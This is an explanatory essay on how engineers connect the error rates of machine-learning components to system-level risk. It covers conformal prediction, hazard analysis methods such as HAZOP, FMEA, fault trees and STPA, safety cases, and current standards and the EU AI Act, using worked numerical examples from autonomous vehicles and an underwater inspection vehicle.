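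In a moving vehicle, successive errors are not exchangeable, because glare or dirt can affect many images in a row. Engineers can handle this by treating each run as one case and recording its largest error. Errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are comparable.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to bound perception error separately in different regions of the state space. A camera may be accurate on a straight road and poor near a corner, so a single limit for both would be needlessly loose on the straight road. Each region has its own allowed failure probability αᵢ, and these add up to 5%, so the chance that a run breaks any region's limit is at most 5%.

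The next step is reachability analysis. Starting from all permitted initial positions, a program calculates, one time step at a time, every position the vehicle could reach if perception errors stay within the limits. If none of these positions touches a wall, at least 95% of runs are safe. The calculation gives no assurance about the other 5%, which may or may not crash.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, using a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method that sets limits by time step, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. For a simulated model racing car with a laser sensor, the total area was almost the same with both methods (2.46 square metres, against 2.47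 with the earlier one), and the guaranteed distance from the wall increased from 20 to 21 centimetres.

The paper describes the blurred images as a distribution shift, since the network had trained on clear ones. But the calibration and test runs had the same blur, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration. The engineer would also have to collect new runs for a new controller.

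### Weighting tests by use

Another approach builds a failure rate out of many small regions of the input space. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate

misclassification rate = Σ *wᵢ* × λ*ᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the probability that an input in use falls in cell *i*, and λ*ᵢ* is the share of inputs in that cell that the component gets wrong. The weights come from the operational profile, which they estimate from collected data. They estimate λ*ᵢ* by making small random changes to inputs and counting the errors, which is a test of local robustness. The cells have to be small enough for all the inputs in one of them to have the same correct label.

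Both factors are uncertain. If they are independent, the variance of one cell's contribution is

λ² × Var(*w*) + *w*² × Var(λ) + Var(*w*) × Var(λ).

For example, a cell that receives 10% of inputs (standard deviation 2 percentage points) and has an error rate of 2% (standard deviation 0.5 points) contributes 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 points. Dong and colleagues add the variances over all the cells to get an upper bound. An engineer can then use the result as the component's entry in a fault tree.

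Their figures show why such a bound needs checking. For one artificial dataset, the estimated misclassification rate was 0.489% and the published 97.5% upper bound was 0.490%, but the network misclassified 1.8% of test points. If those points came from the same operational profile, the bound is far too low. On a second dataset, the test error was 8.0% and the upper bound was 0.83%.

A likely reason is that the method labels cells without data by a vote among the network's own predictions, so if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts it as right. The published bounds also seem to use the variance where the formula requires its square root. Correcting this would raise the first bound only to about 0.88%, and no correction is needed if the column labelled as variance actually contains standard deviations.

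The method also assumes, among other things, that the collected data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, because developers tend to collect training data with similar numbers of common and rare cases. Images have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues estimate the profile from a compressed description of each image and test only a sample of cells.

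### Conditions missing from the model

All these methods calculate risk within a model, and critics object that a precise figure can make people forget what the model leaves out. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee call uncertainty about what is left out ontological uncertainty, to distinguish it from doubt about the values in a model. They imagine astronomers who know of two planets and have measured their orbits many times. More measurements make the predicted positions more exact, until a third planet disturbs the orbits. However many times the astronomers had measured the two orbits, their model would still have lacked the third planet.

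The TaxiNet example supports the objection. The calculation that pooled bright and dark images gave a failure probability of 0.307, and a confidence interval around that figure would not have shown that the probability for a dark taxiway was 0.551. An engineer would find this only by thinking to separate the images by lighting.

Defenders of the calculations can answer that bounds, unlike a list of worries, show where evidence is missing. A confusion matrix row based on few images has a wide interval, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such intervals to decide what data to collect. The table of sensor methods shows that joint tests would be more useful than further separate tests. Without numbers, a team might well spend its whole budget improving a camera whose error rate is already known well enough.

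That answer works only for gaps that the model represents, but engineers can include a rough allowance for the rest. They can estimate the chance that the next encounter will be a new kind of situation by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters, a method known as Good-Turing estimation. If a fleet has logged 100,000 encounters and 100 kinds of situation have appeared only once, that chance is about 0.1%. Nobody knows how dangerous a new kind would be, so its probability of harm has to range from 0 to 1. Adding this allowance to the day-and-night example changes the risk from a single figure of 0.000209 per encounter to a range from 0.000209 to about 0.0012.

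Nearly all of that range comes from surprises, and testing the detector on more pedestrians would not narrow it. The 0.1% is also uncertain, because it depends on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. But a developer who reports only the lower figure is assuming that every surprise will be harmless. Gansch and Adee argue that a car can hardly be designed to tolerate unknown conditions, because designers can only build in what they know. They favour restricting where the car operates and continuing to observe it after release, so that developers can add each new kind of situation to the model once someone has seen it.

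## Hazard analysis and safety cases

A risk calculation covers only the events included in it. Hazard analysis is the search for those events, and a safety case is the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers work out what each component must achieve to keep harm at a tolerable level, and what harm each component's weaknesses could cause.

### From a tolerable risk to a component target

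Werling and colleagues begin with accident statistics. In their illustrative figures, manual driving in motorway traffic jams leads to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then list the car's possible dangerous behaviours without asking what might cause them, because a collision does the same damage whether a software bug or a missed detection led to it. Each behaviour gets a share of the allowed injury rate. When a slower car cuts in, for example,

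injury rate = rate of cut-ins × P(late reaction) × P(collision | late reaction) × P(severe injury | collision).

The remaining figures here are invented. Suppose the company wants its car to be three times as safe as a human driver and allots a tenth of the total to cut-ins. That allows 5 × 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour. If a dangerous cut-in happens every ten hours, a fifth of late reactions lead to a collision, and one collision in 200 causes a severe injury, the highest acceptable probability of a late reaction is

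5 × 10⁻⁹ / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.005) = 0.00005,

or one cut-in in 20,000.

Redundancy can meet a target like this with fairly ordinary sensors. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor missed no pedestrians, another missed one and the third missed two. If their misses are independent, the car's estimated failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Engineers testing the whole car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. But if something makes two sensors miss a pedestrian together once in 10,000 encounters, the failure rate is ten times as high and more than twice the limit of one in 20,000.

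Engineers can also change the product. Werling and colleagues' example system hands control back to the driver in rain. They write that such changes usually reduce risk the most but can also make the target stricter, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the easier conditions that remain.

A failure-rate target is harder to check for software, because engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Standards therefore link these targets to development methods. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, grades allowed failure rates by powers of ten and recommends more demanding methods for lower rates. ISO 26262 assigns a similar grade using tables of severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control. Developers can meet a grade by following its methods, without anyone measuring how often their software fails.

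### One weakness in three analyses

Dong and colleagues analysed the hazards of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. A learned component recognises objects in camera images, a planner chooses a path, and the vehicle has to keep a safe distance from whatever it inspects. In the simplified version below, the safe distance is 1 metre, a sonar warns the vehicle when it gets too close, and all the numbers are invented. The component's accuracy is too low, because it misses 1% of pipes even in clear water. It is not robust, because it misses 20% in murky water. It may also be biased, reading every distance 0.3 metres too long.

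In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of experts looks for deviations from what the designers intended. They apply guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "wrong" to each flow of information. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what it could lead to and what would prevent the harm. In Dong and colleagues' study, a misclassification can cause object detection to pass a wrong value to the planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection.

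Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended HAZOP to the way developers build and train a model. They class "low prediction accuracy" as a latent hazard, since a model cannot cause a collision by itself, and trace it to labelling mistakes and incomplete data. They also add guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. One of their safeguards is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a threshold, X. A HAZOP can show that this threshold matters, but it gives no way to calculate it.

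Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the component. Engineers list each way it can fail, with the causes, the effects and any existing safeguard. They often score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product can only rank the failures, because a severity of 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a severity of 4.

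A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, here "vehicle too close to a pipe", and works back to its causes. The table shows how the component's three weaknesses appear in each analysis.

| Weakness | HAZOP | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | "No object" passed to the planner | Missed pipe, so the vehicle plans a path too close to it | "Pipe missed in clear water", 1% |
| Not robust | "No object", with murky water as the cause | The same failure and effect, with murky water as the cause | "Pipe missed in murky water", 20% |
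| Biased (distances too long) | "More distance" than the true value | Distance overestimated, so the vehicle stops too close | A fault present on every approach or on none |

If one approach in ten is in murky water and the sonar fails to warn 0.1% of the time, the probability that the vehicle misses a pipe and gets no warning is

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.000029.

The bias is harder to represent in the tree. If the planner is set to keep the vehicle 1.2 metres from the pipe, the offset brings it to 0.9 metres every time. Engineers who think there is a 5% chance of such an offset can add 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, to the total. But this figure is an average over possible vehicles, and the actual vehicle has either no added risk or an added risk of about 0.001 on every approach.

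Suppose the tolerable probability is 0.00002 per approach. Checking the camera against a known distance before each mission would reveal the offset. The remaining probability would then allow the component to miss at most 11% of pipes in murky water, so Qi and colleagues' X would be 89% there. Alternatively, the engineers could leave the component unchanged and reduce the sonar's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.069%. A component's target therefore depends on design choices elsewhere in the system, and Dong and colleagues recommend trying different combinations to find the most practical one.

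They had no figure for the tolerable risk of their own vehicle. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but note that data on it may be lacking.

A purely bottom-up analysis can end in a safety goal that nobody can test. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues turn poor generalisation in automated driving into the goal of ensuring reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios. Someone still has to decide how reliable detection must be, and in which scenarios, before a test can show whether a detector meets that goal.

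### When every part meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that all this concentrates on failures. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires.
2. Accidents can arise from interactions between components, people and surroundings, and not only from a component's failure.
3. Components that all meet their specifications can therefore cause an accident together.
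4. So making every component reliable does not make the system safe.

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives two examples that support the third step. In the first, a lane-keeping component might correctly locate road markings and measure the distance to them, but the markings could be old ones that a road crew had removed. The car would then drift into the next lane. In the second, a drone learns that banking left avoids a collision, which is true in many situations. But if it meets an aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so banking left could cause a crash.

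These specifications could be called wrong. If the first had required the component to ignore removed markings, the component would have failed to meet it, and ordinary failure analysis would apply. But someone has to think of removed markings before writing that requirement. The training examples that serve as a learned component's specification always have gaps, so meeting that specification is good evidence of safety only for the interactions it covers.

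### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. She and John Thomas describe its four steps in a 2018 handbook.

Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the underwater vehicle, one loss is damage to a pipeline, and the hazard is being less than a metre from it. A loss need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, gives loss of fairness as an example. A team could therefore also list a detector that misses one group of people more often than another.

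Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. Here the operator gives the planner a mission, the planner commands the thrusters, and the camera and sonar report what is nearby.

They then ask when each command would be unsafe. Moving away from a pipe, for instance, could be unsafe if the planner

- doesn't order it when the vehicle is too close,
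- orders it when something is behind the vehicle,
- orders it too late, or
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. Low accuracy, poor robustness and bias enter at this stage as reasons the planner might have wrong information about its surroundings. But the planner can also give an unsafe command when its information is correct. One safeguard in Dong and colleagues' study is to keep the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. If the camera component correctly reports uncertainty about a pipe, the planner could correctly back away and hit a second pipe behind the vehicle. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the general case, in which every part of the control loop works properly but the state of the system and its surroundings makes the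 command unsafe.

The fault tree above has no branch for this accident because no component failed. Using STPA, analysts would derive a design constraint from it, for example that the vehicle may back away only through water it has already mapped.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google which suggests that the method finds real problems. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight, and it concerns service failures rather than injuries.

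HAZOP is easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA, according to a comparison that Qi and colleagues cite. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a hazard analysis is valid only for the system the engineers have drawn, and that a more detailed drawing makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. The paper also notes that some accident researchers think extra controls add complexity and therefore new ways to fail, a concern that applies here because backing away when uncertain was an extra control.

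### Can anyone know the probabilities?

According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Leveson considers component failure rates incomplete and probability itself unknowable, so she thinks engineers should design against defined losses instead of calculating how likely they are.

The opposing tradition is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed in aerospace and nuclear power. In a nuclear plant, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. Its defenders can accept Leveson's first conclusion and still reject her second. Once STPA has revealed the second pipe, an analyst can add it to the model. If the vehicle backs away on 2% of approaches and has another pipe within reach behind it on one in 1,000 of those, the probability is

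0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002,

which uses up the whole budget before anyone counts a missed pipe. STPA found the problem, but only the calculation shows that it matters as much as all the permitted detection errors together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* likewise suggests feeding the scenarios it finds into risk assessments.

This answer works less well for events with no record. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace the steps by which these could harm society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

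Wide probability ranges get wider when an analyst multiplies them. If a path to harm has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the whole path has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000. That range may still be enough to reject a system if the tolerable level is one in a billion, but it is too wide to choose between two systems that are both near one in 100,000.

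Wisakanto and colleagues concede to critics that fault trees can fall short for AI, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and because an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram includes. Their version therefore gives up much of what made the older calculations trustworthy and relies more on expert judgement.

Estimates are still useful, mainly because anyone who releases a system has already judged its risk to be low enough, and a written estimate lets others challenge that judgement. Werling and colleagues also find that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than words alone. But numbers are much easier to justify for missed pipes, which engineers can count, than for a new kind of behaviour in a system nobody has used before. For new behaviour of this kind, a design that prevents the loss whatever its probability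 is more useful than a better estimate.

### How a safety case connects the claims

A safety case sets out why a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks this into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. Regulators already require safety cases in some industries, including nuclear energy in the UK.

For the underwater vehicle, the system claim might be that the probability of coming too close to a pipe is at most 0.00002 per approach, and that this is acceptable. The component claim is that the camera component misses at most 1% of pipes in clear water and 11% in murky water. The second claim supports the first only if several others are true:

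- the level of 0.00002 really is tolerable,
- the fault tree includes every important cause,
- no more than one approach in ten is in murky water, and
- the sonar fails at most 0.1% of the time, even when the camera has missed the pipe.

A test report on the camera component does not cover any of these, and the argument usually has a gap here. Dong and colleagues' template includes a claim that the fault tree is sufficient, but they do not develop it because it is outside the scope of their paper. They also argue only for the component's classifications, leaving position estimates, detection speed and object tracking to later work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds a similar gap in another set of argument templates for machine learning, which do not fully connect to the safety case for the whole system.

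In the talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) points out that engineers want a guarantee about how the component behaves across its conditions of use, but can measure only properties such as precision and recall on a limited sample. To support the component claim, they have to argue both that the sample represents those conditions and that the measured properties are enough to establish that guarantee.

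The paper itself, by Burton and Herd (2023), traces the doubt to several places. The environment is too complex to model completely, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system interprets those observations with models that may be wrong. The argument built on top of all this can be wrong too. Burton and Herd use an existing method that examines three kinds of assertion in a safety case, and the talk applies it to a pedestrian detector:

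| Assertion | What could be wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The context is right | Engineers disagree about what counts as a pedestrian, or where one might appear | Require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not |
| The evidence is sound | The test images do not represent the road | Analyse the results statistically and use several kinds of test |
| The conclusion follows | The argument leaves out a cause of errors | Analyse causes systematically and test them with experiments |

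Different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. For example, statistics can't help with a kind of pedestrian that nobody has thought of. Requiring the car to detect every obstacle removes part of that problem because the car no longer has to decide what is human, but it may then brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. If a case rested on five independent assertions and engineers were 95% sure of each, they could be only 77% sure that all five were true. But Burton and Herd point out that such methods need reliable confidence values for the parts, and those values are partly subjective.

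In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found in experiments that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance, and they propose reporting a range instead. Burton's talk recommends compensating for the remaining uncertainty with cautious assumptions or with safeguards elsewhere in the system. It also suggests that a convincing safety case is much easier to make for a simple model that estimates a sensor reading than for a deep network that predicts what pedestrians will do.

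### What standards and law require

A developer can report a component's accuracy without showing how it affects the system's risk. Current standards and laws differ in how far they allow this.

Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, start building a safety argument early, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They derive the AI system's requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements already allocated to it, its range of inputs and the weaknesses that appear in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this process to a learned component that estimates how much charge a battery has left.

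Werling and colleagues objected that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the allocation to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, suggests such an allocation for self-driving cars but is vague about how to do it. The standards also fit some components badly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a language model in a vehicle, where a slow answer could delay steering, and finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

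The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. In it, EASA asks applicants to assess the safety of the AI-based system and, as part of that assessment, to define performance metrics for the learned component. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. This comes close to requiring applicants to demonstrate a connection between the model's performance and the system's safety, but the concept paper is guidance and not binding law.

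DNV, a company that certifies ships and energy installations, takes a similar approach in its position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. According to DNV's summary (2026), the paper calls for a model of the whole system, including people and surroundings, and a structured argument that links a claim such as "the system is safe" to evidence and assumptions. DNV wants developers to keep updating that argument as models and conditions change. It says the paper is in line with its recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671. Such an argument has to connect the component with the system, but the summary does not prescribe a calculation or a level of acceptable risk.

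The EU AI Act covers this subject in two articles on high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand and suited to its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. For systems that keep learning after release, it also covers biased outputs that feed back into later inputs.

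Neither article requires a provider to derive the thresholds from the acceptable risk. A careful provider would do so, because it is hard to call a level of accuracy appropriate without knowing the consequences of the errors. But a provider could instead choose its industry's usual threshold and assess the risk separately.

| Document | Status | Must component metrics be connected to system risk? |
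|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, to targets that someone has already allocated |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Yes, through the safety assessment |
| DNV position paper | Voluntary | Yes, by argument, with no set calculation |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law | Partly: the provider must assess risk and set suitable thresholds, but need not derive one from the other |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | No: accuracy must be appropriate and the provider must report it |

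Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cars and aircraft are largely outside both articles, because the EU regulates them under separate laws and has to write the AI requirements into those. A manufacturer that has to show that the risk of an emergency-braking system missing a pedestrian is acceptable therefore still relies mainly on vehicle rules and on standards that let it choose the method.
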